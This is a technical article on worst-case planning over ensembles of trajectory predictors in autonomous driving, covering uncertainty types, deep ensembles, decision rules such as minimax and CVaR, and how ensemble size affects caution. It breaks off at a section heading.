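# Worst-case planning over an ensemble of trajectory predictors in autonomous driving

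## How self-driving cars forecast and plan, and why forecasts fail in rare situations

Worst-case planning over an ensemble is a method for choosing the path of a self-driving car, the ego vehicle, when its forecasts of other traffic may be wrong. The car needs forecasts because changing speed takes time, and an abrupt change is uncomfortable or dangerous for the people inside. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Shifts* that the software must predict where other road users might be a few seconds ahead. A trajectory predictor, a neural network trained on recorded traffic, makes that forecast. In the worst-case method, engineers train several predictors and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the training data did not cover the situation. The ego vehicle then takes the path that comes out best under the least favourable forecast.

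### One planning cycle at a left turn

A driver making an unprotected left turn crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow to hold it back. The driver has to find a gap, and its size depends on what the oncoming drivers do. In Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike*, Nathaniel Fairfield, an engineer at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, explains the difficulty by saying that "understanding people is hard."

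Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at a green light while a car approaches from the other side at 50 km/h, about 14 metres per second. The car is 60 metres away, so it will reach the junction in a little over four seconds. The software's steps during that time are easiest to follow in the design from *Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2022), which has a separate component for each step.

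A self-driving car's software first uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to locate each nearby object and estimate its speed. The trajectory predictor then uses each object's recent movement to forecast its positions over the next few seconds. The recordings that Malinin and colleagues published from the test fleet of the Russian company Yandex follow a common format, in which the predictor uses the first five seconds of a ten-second scene to forecast the other five. The most likely forecast for an oncoming car is that it drives straight on, but it may also brake or turn off. Waymo says its software predicts many possible paths for each road user.

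Next the planner, the software that chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed, generates candidate trajectories. Zhou and colleagues' planner starts from a reference path through the turn and picks ten end points that differ in how far along the path they lie and how far to the side. It connects the car's present state to each end point with a smooth curve, a fifth-degree polynomial. In some candidates the car goes immediately, and in others it creeps forward or holds back. The collision check then steps through each candidate in time and compares the ego vehicle's position with the forecast positions of everything else. Any overlap adds an infinite penalty, which rules the candidate out. For each remaining candidate, the planner adds up penalties for jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, a measure of discomfort), the time the manoeuvre takes and the distance from the reference path.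 It chooses the candidate with the lowest total, and a control module steers the car along it.

A tenth of a second later, the oncoming car has moved 1.4 metres and the cycle starts again. Constant replanning corrects many forecasting errors, since it becomes clear within a few cycles if an oncoming car is not slowing as forecast. Replanning helps much less once the front of the ego vehicle is in the oncoming lane, because few good candidates remain. The collision check does not catch these errors because it uses the forecast as given. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that the oncoming car will stop, the "go now" candidate passes the check and is probably chosen because it is the quickest.

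### How researchers score forecasts and test planners

The usual score for a forecast is displacement error, the distance between forecast and actual positions. Researchers either average it over the whole forecast (average displacement error, ADE) or take it at the final time step (final displacement error, FDE). If a forecast misses by 0.5, 1, 2, 3.5 and 5 metres at one-second intervals, its ADE is 2.4 metres and its FDE is 5 metres. For predictors that output several possible futures, researchers often score only the one closest to what happened and call the result minADE or minFDE.

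Displacement metrics such as average displacement error (ADE) are easy to compute but reveal rather little about driving. A two-metre error along the lane may be harmless, while a two-metre error sideways can put a car in the ego vehicle's path, and ADE treats them alike. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) concludes from its tests that ADE on recordings does not reliably indicate driving performance. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that using ADE to grade the ego vehicle's own plan adds a further problem, because the plan is compared with one recorded future even where several would have been reasonable.

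Computing displacement error on a recording is an open-loop test, meaning that the software's output doesn't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives, so its choices affect the rest of the test. The simulator of nuPlan, a widely used planning benchmark, runs closed-loop tests. According to *CoPlanner* (2025), each run starts from a recorded traffic scene and lasts 15 seconds at ten steps per second. The other cars either replay their recorded movements or react to the ego vehicle by following a simple driving rule.

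Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same systems differently, and Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. An open-loop test covers only the situations that the human driver got into, so it misses those that a planner creates when it is in control, where one small error can lead to the next. Open-loop scoring also penalizes a safe plan for differing from the recorded one. But closed-loop results depend on the simulator's artificial traffic and on details of the controller, so Guan and colleagues recommend using both recorded data and reactive simulation.

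### The long tail

Most driving, and therefore most recorded driving, is uneventful. Xu and colleagues at Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs for difficult situations such as construction zones, cars cutting in, and animals or furniture on the road. Automatic screening picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent. Human reviewers then kept about 30 percent of that material, or roughly 0.03 percent of all the driving. The exact share depends on what Waymo's criteria counted as difficult.

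Engineers call such situations the long tail, after the shape of a graph in which a few kinds of scene occur very often and many others occur a handful of times or never. Rare situations are not always dangerous, and *SAIL* (2026) criticises studies that judge a case by scarcity or forecasting difficulty alone and ignore how severe a collision would be. The predictor, however, fails because of scarcity. Training adjusts the network to lower its average error over all recordings, and a kind of scene that makes up a few hundredths of a percent of the data barely affects that average. A network can therefore score very well overall and still get nearly all of those scenes wrong.

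More driving data improves forecasts in rare situations, but slowly. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that it can take billions of kilometres of natural driving to encounter a given rare case again, and in the meantime the car operates with a known weakness.

Zhou and colleagues argue that predicting probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because the network learns them from the same lopsided data. During training, the network gets a better score the more probability it puts on what actually happened in each recording. Thousands of similar scenes push its probabilities towards the true frequencies. When the data contains only one scene of a given kind, or none, hardly anything corrects the probabilities, and the network carries over patterns from scenes that look similar. It is then often confidently wrong, instead of spreading its probability over several outcomes. *Simple and Scalable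 Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes overconfidence as a general tendency of neural networks.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a car that completes an ordinary right turn at a junction and then unexpectedly turns left. A single predictor may output a range of futures in which the car continues turning right at different speeds, none of which includes the left turn. *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduces a predictor built for rare situations, but even that predictor gave high probability to forward motion when a vehicle reversed on a two-way road.

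Planners can also leave a wider margin around every other car. Zhou and colleagues find fixed margins unsatisfactory because they make the self-driving car too cautious where forecasts are good and still fail where a forecast is off by more than the margin. A better safeguard would make the car more cautious in scenes that are less familiar to the predictor, which requires a way to measure that unfamiliarity.

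### Two kinds of uncertainty

Ignorance of this sort differs from ordinary unpredictability, or aleatoric uncertainty, which is uncertainty in the world itself. Malinin and colleagues give the example of a car at a T-junction whose driver has not indicated. The car may go left or right, and a predictor with unlimited recordings of that junction still could not tell which. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as what remains for someone who knows the true probabilities exactly. The self-driving car can reduce it by measuring something extra, such as the angle of the other car's front wheels, but not by collecting more recordings of the same kind.

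Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Malinin and colleagues give the example of a company that has driven mostly in a few places and then moves its fleet to a new city, where road layouts and driving habits differ. This mismatch between training conditions and conditions in use is called distribution shift. Training on recordings from the new city would reduce the uncertainty.

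A planner should respond differently to these two kinds of uncertainty. At the T-junction, the forecast "half left, half right" is correct, and the planner should allow for both turns. In the new city, the forecast might be "95 percent straight on", and the planner should doubt the 95 percent figure.

Contrary to the textbook rule, more data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some non-aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data is gathered in the usual way, even though a single observation of a different type would resolve it. A driving equivalent would be a fleet that always waits at a certain junction. A million more recordings of waiting would not show whether oncoming drivers there give way to a car that starts to turn, but one attempt to turn might.

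### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is an easy and popular way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues build several networks of the same design, give each one different random starting weights, shuffle the training data differently for each, and train them separately. Each network is a member of the ensemble, and the number of members is the ensemble size, n, for which they suggest a default of five. Zhou and colleagues apply this method to trajectory predictors, training each member independently on the full dataset from random starting weights.

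The method works because training can produce many different models, depending on the random start. The members' forecasts nearly coincide in situations with many recordings, because every member has to fit the same data, but they tend to scatter when recordings are scarce and little constrains the output.

Some ensembles also train each member on its own random resample of the data to make the members differ, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this hurt performance. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63 percent of the distinct recordings, and networks usually do better with more data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also supports leaving out the resampling, because in its experiments the randomness of training contributed more to the estimated uncertainty than the choice of data did.

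Disagreement among ensemble members can reveal uncertainty that a single member's forecast misses. Suppose each of five members forecasts how far an oncoming car will travel in three seconds, as a mean and a variance (the square of the typical error). The variance of the combined forecast is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. In a familiar scene, the means might be 40, 41, 39, 40 and 40 metres, each with a variance of 4. The variance of the means is 0.4, so the total is 4.4. In an unfamiliar scene, each member's variance might still be 4, but the means might be 40, 28, 45, 33 and 44 metres. The variance of the means is then 42.8, and the total is 46.8.

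As a first approximation, the average of the variances measures aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the means measures epistemic uncertainty. However, *Position* (2025) reviews experiments in which estimates meant for one kind were about as good at detecting the other, and concludes that no exact split is possible.

Ensemble members also don't always disagree in unfamiliar situations. They share a design and a training set, so they can make the same mistake. If no training recording contains a reversing car, five members may all forecast forward motion, and their agreement will look the same as if they were right.

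### When one network forecasts and plans

Many current systems are no longer a strict sequence of separate components. Guan and colleagues survey "end-to-end" designs, which train perception, forecasting and planning together so that every part is optimised for the final plan, though most keep some internal structure such as object lists or maps. Waymo has moved in this direction. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of its model, the World Decoder, both predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates trajectories for the car, which a separate onboard layer then verifies.

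An ensemble works differently in a merged network, because its members may not produce separate forecasts of other cars to compare. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) train each member on recordings of expert driving to estimate how likely an expert would be to drive a given path in a given scene. Each member uses this likelihood to score the ego vehicle's candidate paths. Disagreement is the variance of the log scores across members, which is low in familiar scenes and high in unfamiliar ones. A high score means that a path resembles expert driving, but in an unfamiliar scene this does not guarantee that the path is safe. Filos and colleagues illustrate this with three members and three paths, where two of the members give their highest scores to two different paths that both end in a crash.

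## The worst-case rule: planning against every forecast in the ensemble

An ensemble gives the planner several forecasts of the same traffic, but the car can drive only one path. Zhou and colleagues' planner scores each candidate trajectory against every member's forecast and then combines the scores. Averaging the forecast positions first could produce a path that no member expects. For example, if three members forecast that an oncoming car turns left and two that it turns right, the average shows the car driving roughly straight on.

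### How the planner chooses a path

The candidates come from the method in *Optimal Trajectory Generation for Dynamic Street Scenarios in a Frenet Frame* (Werling, Ziegler and colleagues, 2010). Each candidate is a fifth-degree polynomial that joins the car's present state to one of the ten end points. Its six coefficients are just enough to match position, speed and acceleration at both ends, so the car starts the new manoeuvre without a jolt.

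Comfort is the other reason for using this shape. Among all curves that link two given states in a given time, the fifth-degree polynomial has the smallest integral of squared jerk. Werling and colleagues prove that it remains the best shape when the cost also includes terms for duration and end position. If some other curve had the lowest cost, a fifth-degree polynomial linking the same states in the same time would have less jerk and the same values for the other two terms. Its cost would therefore be lower, which is a contradiction.

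The planner then costs each candidate *k* against the forecast of each member *i*:

cost(*k*, *i*) = 0.1 × *J* + 0.1 × *g*(*T*) + 1.0 × *h*(*b*) + *φ*(*k*, *i*)

*J* is the accumulated squared jerk, *T* is the duration of the manoeuvre and *b* is the sideways distance from the reference path at its end. Zhou and colleagues do not specify the functions *g* and *h*. If *g* is the duration and *h* is the square of the sideways distance, as in Werling and colleagues' formula for sideways movement, then ending one metre off the path carries the same penalty as taking ten seconds longer. The last term, *φ*, is infinite if candidate *k* collides with anything in member *i*'s forecast, and zero otherwise.

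With a single predictor, the planner takes the candidate with the lowest cost. With an ensemble, it first gives each candidate its highest cost under any member:

worst(*k*) = the maximum of cost(*k*, *i*) over all members *i*

The planner then chooses the candidate with the smallest worst(*k*). The published formula for the highest cost has "arg max" where it should have "max". Arg max would return the ensemble member that produces the highest cost, but the final comparison needs the cost itself. If the ensemble has only one member, the method reduces to the ordinary planner.

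The planner finds the worst member separately for each candidate, not once for the whole scene, so one member may determine the score for going and another the score for waiting.

### Why the rule works as a veto

Only the collision term depends on the member. Jerk, duration and offset depend only on the ego vehicle's own curve, so their sum, the base cost, is the same for every member. A candidate's worst-case cost is infinite if it collides with any member's forecast, and otherwise equals its base cost. The planner can therefore skip the maximisation. It deletes every candidate that collides with any member's forecast and takes the remaining one with the lowest base cost.

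This simpler form makes the rule's behaviour easier to predict. Disagreement between members does not by itself rule out a candidate, since members may scatter widely over the future of a car that no candidate comes near. A candidate is rejected whether one member or all of them forecast a collision. Adding a member can remove candidates but cannot restore one. The average rule would make the same choices, because an average that includes one infinite cost is infinite. The two rules can differ only if a collision has a finite cost.

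The all-or-nothing collision check comes from Werling and colleagues. They write that penalties that rise as the car nears an obstacle are complex to tune and can make the car behave unpredictably. Instead, they add a safety distance around the car's outline and widen the outline slightly for later moments in the forecast.

In the veto form, the planner computes each candidate's base cost once and repeats only the forecast and the collision check for each ensemble member. Zhou and colleagues put the theoretical computation at *n* times that of a single predictor, but note that the members could run in parallel. *Mimir* (2025), which presents a different planner, objects that ensembles require engineers to train several models and make deployment much more expensive.

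### Five forecasts at a left turn

Suppose the ego vehicle is again waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. An oncoming car travelling at 14 metres per second is about 36 metres from the conflict point, where the two paths cross. It has just begun to brake. Its driver may be slowing to turn off, or may only be touching the brake briefly before driving on.

The planner has two candidates, with round numbers for their costs. Going now costs 1 and puts the ego vehicle on the conflict point from 1.5 to 3.0 seconds from now. Waiting costs 4, because it takes longer. Five members forecast when the oncoming car will reach the conflict point:

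| Member | Forecast arrival | Going now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 s | clear, cost 1 | clear, cost 4 |
| 2 | 4.0 s | clear, cost 1 | clear, cost 4 |
| 3 | 4.4 s | clear, cost 1 | clear, cost 4 |
| 4 | 3.9 s | clear, cost 1 | clear, cost 4 |
| 5 | 2.6 s | collision, infinite cost | clear, cost 4 |

Members 1 to 4 forecast that the car keeps braking, and member 5 forecasts that it keeps its current speed. A planner that uses only member 1 goes, since 1 is less than 4. Under the worst-case rule, the planner waits because of member 5's forecast.

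The worst-case rule prevents a crash if the oncoming driver carries on, and delays the ego vehicle by a few seconds at most if the driver keeps braking. The delay is short because the ego vehicle plans again a tenth of a second later. Once the oncoming car has visibly slowed, member 5 will probably forecast a later arrival too, and the rule will again allow the ego vehicle to go.

### When a collision has a finite price

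Now suppose a collision adds a finite penalty, *P*, to the base cost. Going then has a cost of 1 + *P* under member 5 and 1 under the other four, while waiting has a cost of 4 under all five. The choice now depends on how the planner combines the five costs.

The average rule takes the mean cost over the members. The best-case rule takes the lowest cost, so it trusts the most favourable forecast, and researchers use it mainly as a comparison. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages a chosen share of the outcomes, starting from the worst. With five members and a share of 40 percent, it averages the worst two. A share of 100 percent gives the average rule, and a share that covers one member gives the worst-case rule. A mean-variance rule penalises disagreement by adding a multiple of the variance between members to the mean cost. When higher scores are better, the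 planner subtracts this term instead. The table uses a multiple of one.

| Rule | Score for going now | The car waits if |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 1 | never |
| Average | 1 + *P*/5 | *P* is above 15 |
| CVaR, worst two of five | 1 + *P*/2 | *P* is above 6 |
| Mean plus variance | 1 + *P*/5 + 0.16*P*² | *P* is above 3.75 |
| Worst case | 1 + *P* | *P* is above 3 |

If a short wait has a penalty of 3, any sensible crash penalty *P* is far above 15, so every rule except the best case makes the car wait in this example. The average rule becomes less cautious as the ensemble grows, however. If one member in a hundred forecasts the crash, the average rule makes the car wait only when *P* is above 300, while the worst-case rule still makes it wait whenever *P* is above 3.

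Unlike the other rules, the mean-variance rule can reject a candidate that is never worse than the one it chooses. Suppose one candidate has a cost of 10 under all five ensemble members, and another has a cost of 10 under one member and 0 under the other four. The second has a mean of 2 and a variance of 16, so it scores 18 against the first's 10, and the planner chooses the first.

The rules also differ when members forecast the probability of a collision rather than a plain yes or no. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2024) calculate each candidate's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, which depends on the masses, relative speed and angle. They take the risk at the most dangerous moment for each road user and add these risks together. Each of five members produces its own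 risk figure, and the planner uses either the average or the highest. They argue that the average limits the effect of a single model's failure, while the maximum helps when one or more models are too optimistic.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) apply the worst-case rule with a finite collision penalty in *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases*. Their planner scores candidates by reward, and a collision subtracts 500. Each ensemble member forecasts the next positions of the surrounding cars as a normal distribution, one time step at a time. For each candidate, the planner uses each member to generate several futures and averages their rewards. The candidate's score is its lowest average under any member, and the planner chooses the candidate with the highest score.

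Within each ensemble member, the planner averages over what other drivers might do, which accounts for aleatoric uncertainty. It then takes the worst case across members to account for epistemic uncertainty. If one in fifty of a member's predicted futures ends in a crash, the candidate loses about 10 points under that member. The candidate remains available, whereas an infinite crash penalty would have ruled it out.

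Other designs compromise between the average and the worst case without an ensemble. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025) uses a single predictor that generates varied futures, and steers some of them towards adversarial behaviour by other cars. For each candidate plan, the planner draws two normal and eight adversarial forecasts and calculates the expected cost over the mixture. The car's caution therefore depends on the mixture proportions, which the engineers set, and not on how unfamiliar the scene is.

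### When no candidate survives

Suppose the penalties are infinite again and the left-turn ensemble has a sixth member, which forecasts that the oncoming car will cut the corner and drive through the spot where the ego vehicle would wait. Going is already unsafe under member 5, and waiting is now unsafe under member 6. Both candidates therefore have an infinite worst-case cost, and the rule has no basis for choosing between them, even though each forecast on its own leaves a safe option.

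Zhou and colleagues' 2022 algorithm has no step for this situation. If every candidate's value is infinite, a program that picks the smallest may return the first candidate in the list, which could be "go".

A finite collision penalty *P* breaks the tie, but badly. Going now has a worst-case cost of 1 + *P* and waiting has 4 + *P*, so the penalty cancels out and the car goes because going is quicker. The average rule gives the same result, since each candidate crashes in one of the six forecasts. Because both rules treat all collisions as equally bad, they simply choose the quicker candidate.

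Adding an emergency stop to the candidates helps in most cases. The 2023 planner has ten candidates, one of which is to brake to a stop as soon as possible. A car turning at 20 km/h can stop in a little over two metres under hard braking, so until its front reaches the oncoming lane, this candidate usually keeps it out of the oncoming car's path. Once the car is blocking the lane, stopping leaves it in that path, and driving on may be safer. Shao and colleagues therefore add emergency acceleration as well as emergency braking. Their planner compares 225 ordinary candidates and 16 emergency ones.

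If all of a planner's emergency candidates fail the collision check, it still needs a way to rank them. Shao and colleagues sort the candidates into tiers by the checks they pass, and use a cost function to choose among them. Because the cost function includes harm, a collision at low speed scores better than one at high speed. In the example, the ego vehicle would favour a candidate that slows down over one that is merely quick.

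### Scoring the ego vehicle's own path

The rule in its original form needs forecasts of other cars. As the previous section described, Filos and colleagues train each member to estimate how likely an expert driver would be to take a given path in a given scene. They call their method robust imitative planning (RIP). Its worst-case version looks for the path *y* that maximises

(the minimum over members *i* of log *q*ᵢ(*y* | *x*)) + log *p*(*G* | *y*)

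Here *x* is what the car's sensors observe, and *q*ᵢ(*y* | *x*) is member *i*'s estimate of how likely an expert is to drive path *y* in that scene. The second term rewards paths that end within a set tolerance of the goal *G*. Higher scores are better, so taking the minimum score over members corresponds to taking the maximum cost in the other planner.

Given the scene and the path so far, each member forecasts the next position as a normal distribution, and the likelihood of the whole path is the product of the likelihoods of its steps. RIP starts from some path and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the score, so it doesn't need a fixed list of candidates. Filos and colleagues also tried choosing from 64 stored paths, which was about twenty times faster, but the stored paths were of little use in unfamiliar scenes.

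Some invented scores for three members and three paths show how the rules can differ:

| Path | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ends in a crash) | −1 | −7 | −4 | −4.0 | −7 |
| B (ends in a crash) | −8 | −2 | −9 | −6.3 | −9 |
| C (safe) | −5 | −5 | −3 | −4.3 | −5 |

Scores closer to zero are better. Member 1 scores path A highest, and that score is high enough to give A the best average. The best-case rule also picks A. The worst-case rule picks C, the only path that no member scores as very unlike expert driving.

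The worst-case rule in RIP scores a path by how likely an expert would be to drive it. The objective has no collision term, so no member of the ensemble can veto a path outright. The rule picks the path whose lowest score across the ensemble is highest, even when every path scores badly. It therefore always returns a path, unlike the planner with infinite penalties, but that path may score poorly under every member.

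RIP's averaging rule takes the mean of the log-likelihoods, which corresponds to the geometric mean of the likelihoods rather than the arithmetic mean. Because a logarithm has no lower limit, a single member with a very low score can decide the outcome under this rule too. For example, if four members give a path −2 and one gives it −40, the average is −9.6, which is worse than a path that all five rate at −5.

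### The case for planning against the worst

Filos and colleagues trace the worst-case rule to a 1939 paper by the statistician Abraham Wald. He proposed judging each option by the greatest loss it could bring and choosing the one for which that loss is smallest. This needs no probabilities for the different possibilities. Filos and colleagues argue that any model consistent with the training data might be the right one, so the planner should act on the most pessimistic of them.

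Under standard decision theory, a decision-maker should instead give each possibility a probability and choose the option with the best expected result. For an ensemble, this gives the average rule, which counts each member equally. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes PETS, a well-known robot-learning method of this general type that plans with futures sampled across the members of an ensemble.

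Equal weights are hard to justify. Under the average rule, member 5's forecast at the left turn counts as a one-in-five chance of a crash. That figure comes from the number of networks the engineers trained and the random initialization of each. Nobody has measured how often drivers in such a scene brake and then carry on, and in a rare scene nobody can, because the recordings are missing.

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler developed a theory for decisions of this kind in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). In a common illustration, one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this preference, because if red is less likely than one half, black must be more likely.

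In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, a person holds a set of probability distributions instead of one. The person works out each option's expected result under every distribution and chooses the option whose lowest expected result is highest. For the second urn, the set might range from mostly red to mostly black, so a bet on either colour has a low expected result in the worst case.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this behaviour from conditions on a person's preferences. One is uncertainty aversion, which means that splitting a stake between two equally attractive options is never worse than taking either alone. Another is certainty-independence, which means that someone who prefers option *f* to option *g* keeps that preference when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third option whose result is fixed. Gilboa and Schmeidler drop the classical requirement that this hold for any third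 option, because mixing with an uncertain one can offset risks and so reasonably change the preference. Apart from a trivial case, the person's preferences determine the set of distributions uniquely.

The 2023 planner closely matches the theory. Each ensemble member gives a probability distribution over what the other cars will do, and the planner chooses the candidate whose lowest expected reward across the members is highest. In the theory, the set also contains every weighted mixture of its distributions, but including them doesn't change the worst case. At the left turn, if member 5 has weight *w*, the expected cost of going is 1 + *wP*. This is highest when all the weight is on member 5, which gives the worst-case score of 1 + *P*. Planning against the worst member therefore guards against every possible weighting of the members, so the planner doesn't have to choose one.

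The theorem shows that a consistent decision-maker can follow the worst-case rule, but not that five networks with different starting weights form the right set. If all five make the same mistake, the worst case over the ensemble can be far from the worst case on the road. A set that contained every conceivable distribution would be useless because, for any path, some conceivable forecast has a car hitting the ego vehicle. An ensemble limits the worst case to forecasts from models that fit the recorded data, and the value of the rule depends on how well that limit works.

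### One odd member can decide for all

The standard objection to the worst-case rule is that any single member can determine the planner's choice. Suppose one member was trained slightly wrong and forecasts that oncoming cars will swerve into the ego vehicle's lane at most junctions. The planner then rules out going at most junctions, however many accurate members the ensemble has. Filos and colleagues raise a related worry about a model that is "pessimistic but trivial" and suggest CVaR for such cases.

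Zhou and colleagues concede that planning for the worst case can lead to deadlocks in which the ego vehicle cannot move. They consider this necessary in rare situations where a more efficient choice cannot guarantee its performance. They add that the car replans continually and can move once it has enough confidence. Replanning works well for the braking car, whose speed soon shows what its driver intends, but less well when two cars have stopped and each is waiting for the other. Nothing in the scene changes, so the outlying ensemble member can make the same forecast in every cycle.

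Engineers can reduce the number of odd forecasts that reach the planner. In the 2023 planner, a car's forecast positions must stay within what its dynamics allow, which removes physically impossible swerves. An ensemble member that makes strange forecasts in common situations will have a high error on recorded driving, so engineers can retrain or drop it.

Neither measure settles how to treat a member that differs from the others only in rare scenes. It may have learned something false, or it may be the only one that is right. At the left turn, member 5 looks like an outlier among the five forecasts, but it is also the only member whose forecast would prevent a crash if the driver carried on. Recordings cannot show whether it is right, because the scene is rare. Dropping outliers in such scenes discards the information the ensemble was built to provide.

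A planner can also require more than one member to forecast a collision before it removes a candidate. Shao and colleagues remove a candidate when the share of members that forecast a collision exceeds a threshold. With five members and a threshold of 0.3, at least two must forecast one. But their planner checks each road user separately. If one member forecasts a crash with a van and another forecasts a crash with a cyclist, neither share exceeds 0.3, so the candidate passes even though two of the five members forecast a collision. The risk term in the cost can still penalize it.

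Disagreement can also be a signal to stop relying on the learned models. In one version of RIP, Filos and colleagues measure the variance of the members' scores for the chosen path. If it exceeds a threshold, the car asks a human driver to take over, though they mention switching to a safe standard policy as an alternative. They set the threshold on separate validation data so that the system misses only a chosen share of dangerous cases. An outlier member can then trigger a handover but cannot steer the car towards a particular path.

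Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) use a similar idea in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Their car has a learned driving policy and a baseline policy, and each ensemble member estimates the value of both. The car uses the learned policy only if the share of members that give it the higher value is above a threshold, the members' average value is also higher for it, and the training data contains enough similar situations. If the learned policy chose to go at the left turn and the baseline chose to wait, four of the five members would give the learned policy the higher value. With a threshold of 0.9 the car would wait, and with a threshold of 0.7 it could go if the other two conditions held. The engineers choose the threshold in advance, and it determines how much the one member that disagrees affects the decision.

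## What theory says about ensemble size and guarantees

Under the worst-case rule, the number of ensemble members, n, affects how cautious the car is, and part of this effect can be derived without experiments. Adding a member can remove candidate trajectories from the permitted set but cannot add any, so the base cost of the chosen candidate never falls as n grows.

This argument applies to adding members to an existing ensemble. A planner using ten newly trained networks can be less cautious in a particular scene than one using five others, because the five may include an unusually pessimistic member. Having fewer candidates also does not always slow the car, since the planner may choose to go if a new member's forecast rules out waiting.

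### What each extra member adds

Ensemble members differ only through the randomness of training, so for a given scene and candidate plan, a newly trained member has some probability *p* of forecasting a collision. The training runs are independent, so at least one of *n* members rejects the plan with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose an oncoming car is about to run a red light, and one training run in five produces a network that predicts this. In another scene nothing is wrong, but one run in twenty produces a network that predicts a crash.

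| Members | Chance of noticing the real danger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% |

In this example, going from ten members to twenty raises the chance of noticing the danger by 10 percentage points and the chance of a false alarm by 24, so the last ten members mostly cause needless stops. The balance depends on *p*, which engineers can estimate by training many networks, but only for recorded scenes. If the training data contain nothing that would lead any network to forecast the danger, *p* is zero and a larger ensemble does not help.

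### The worst of n forecasts

At the left turn, the dangerous case is an oncoming car that arrives earlier than all n ensemble members predict. If the real arrival time and the n forecasts are exchangeable, meaning that the n + 1 times are equally likely to fall in any order, then each is equally likely to be the earliest. The real car therefore arrives before every forecast with probability 1/(n + 1). This result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, but exchangeability is a strong assumption.

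If the forecasts also follow a normal distribution, we can calculate how far the most extreme of n forecasts lies from the mean on average. The last column below shows the result for a turn where the forecast arrival times have a mean of 4.0 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds.

| Members | Chance that the real car beats every forecast | Average distance of the earliest forecast from the mean | Earliest forecast, on average |
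|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 standard deviations | 4.0 s |
| 2 | 33% | 0.56 | 3.7 s |
| 5 | 17% | 1.16 | 3.4 s |
| 10 | 9% | 1.54 | 3.2 s |
| 20 | 5% | 1.87 | 3.1 s |

Adding a second member lowers the chance of a miss by 17 points, while adding the eleventh through twentieth lowers it by about 4 in total. Lowering the chance to 1 percent takes 99 members. When forecasts are normally distributed, the extremes move away from the mean slowly as members are added, and the earliest of 100 forecasts is on average only 2.5 standard deviations from the mean.

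A one-in-six chance of a miss does not imply a one-in-six chance of a crash. A miss includes cases where the real car arrives only a hundredth of a second before the earliest forecast, and the ego vehicle replans ten times a second.

### Shared and private errors

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the real future behaves like one more forecast. To see what happens when it doesn't, write each forecast as

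forecast of member *i* = truth + *s* + *e*ᵢ

Here *s* is the shared error, which is the same for every member. The private error *e*ᵢ comes from the randomness of member *i*'s training run and averages to zero over many runs.

*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) shows that averaging n members divides the variance of the error specific to each member by n. Taking the worst case over n members instead moves the forecast outward by the most extreme of these individual errors. Neither operation changes *s*, the error the members share.

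Suppose all the recorded drivers at one kind of junction braked for turning cars, and the ego vehicle now meets a driver who doesn't. Every ensemble member forecasts this driver's arrival about one second too late, and each also has its own independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. The earliest of five forecasts is on average 0.35 seconds earlier than a typical one, and the earliest of twenty is 0.56 seconds earlier. For the earliest forecast to be a full second earlier on average, the ensemble would need well over a thousand members.

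The shared error also varies from scene to scene. If both kinds of error are normal with mean zero, the chance that the real car goes beyond every forecast depends on how large the shared error is compared with the private ones.

| Members | No shared error | Shared error as large as private | Shared error three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 43% |
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 35% |
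| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 31% |
| 20 | one in a million | 5% | 27% |

When the two errors are equally large, the chance is again 1/(n + 1). Exchangeability implies this equality, because the truth then lies about as far from the centre of the forecasts as a typical forecast does. When the shared error is three times the other, enlarging the ensemble from five to twenty predictors lowers the chance only from 35 to 27 percent.

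Engineers can't tell from the forecasts which column applies, because the spread among members reflects only their private errors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns of the same problem in neural networks used in place of engineering simulations.

### Does disagreement measure ignorance?

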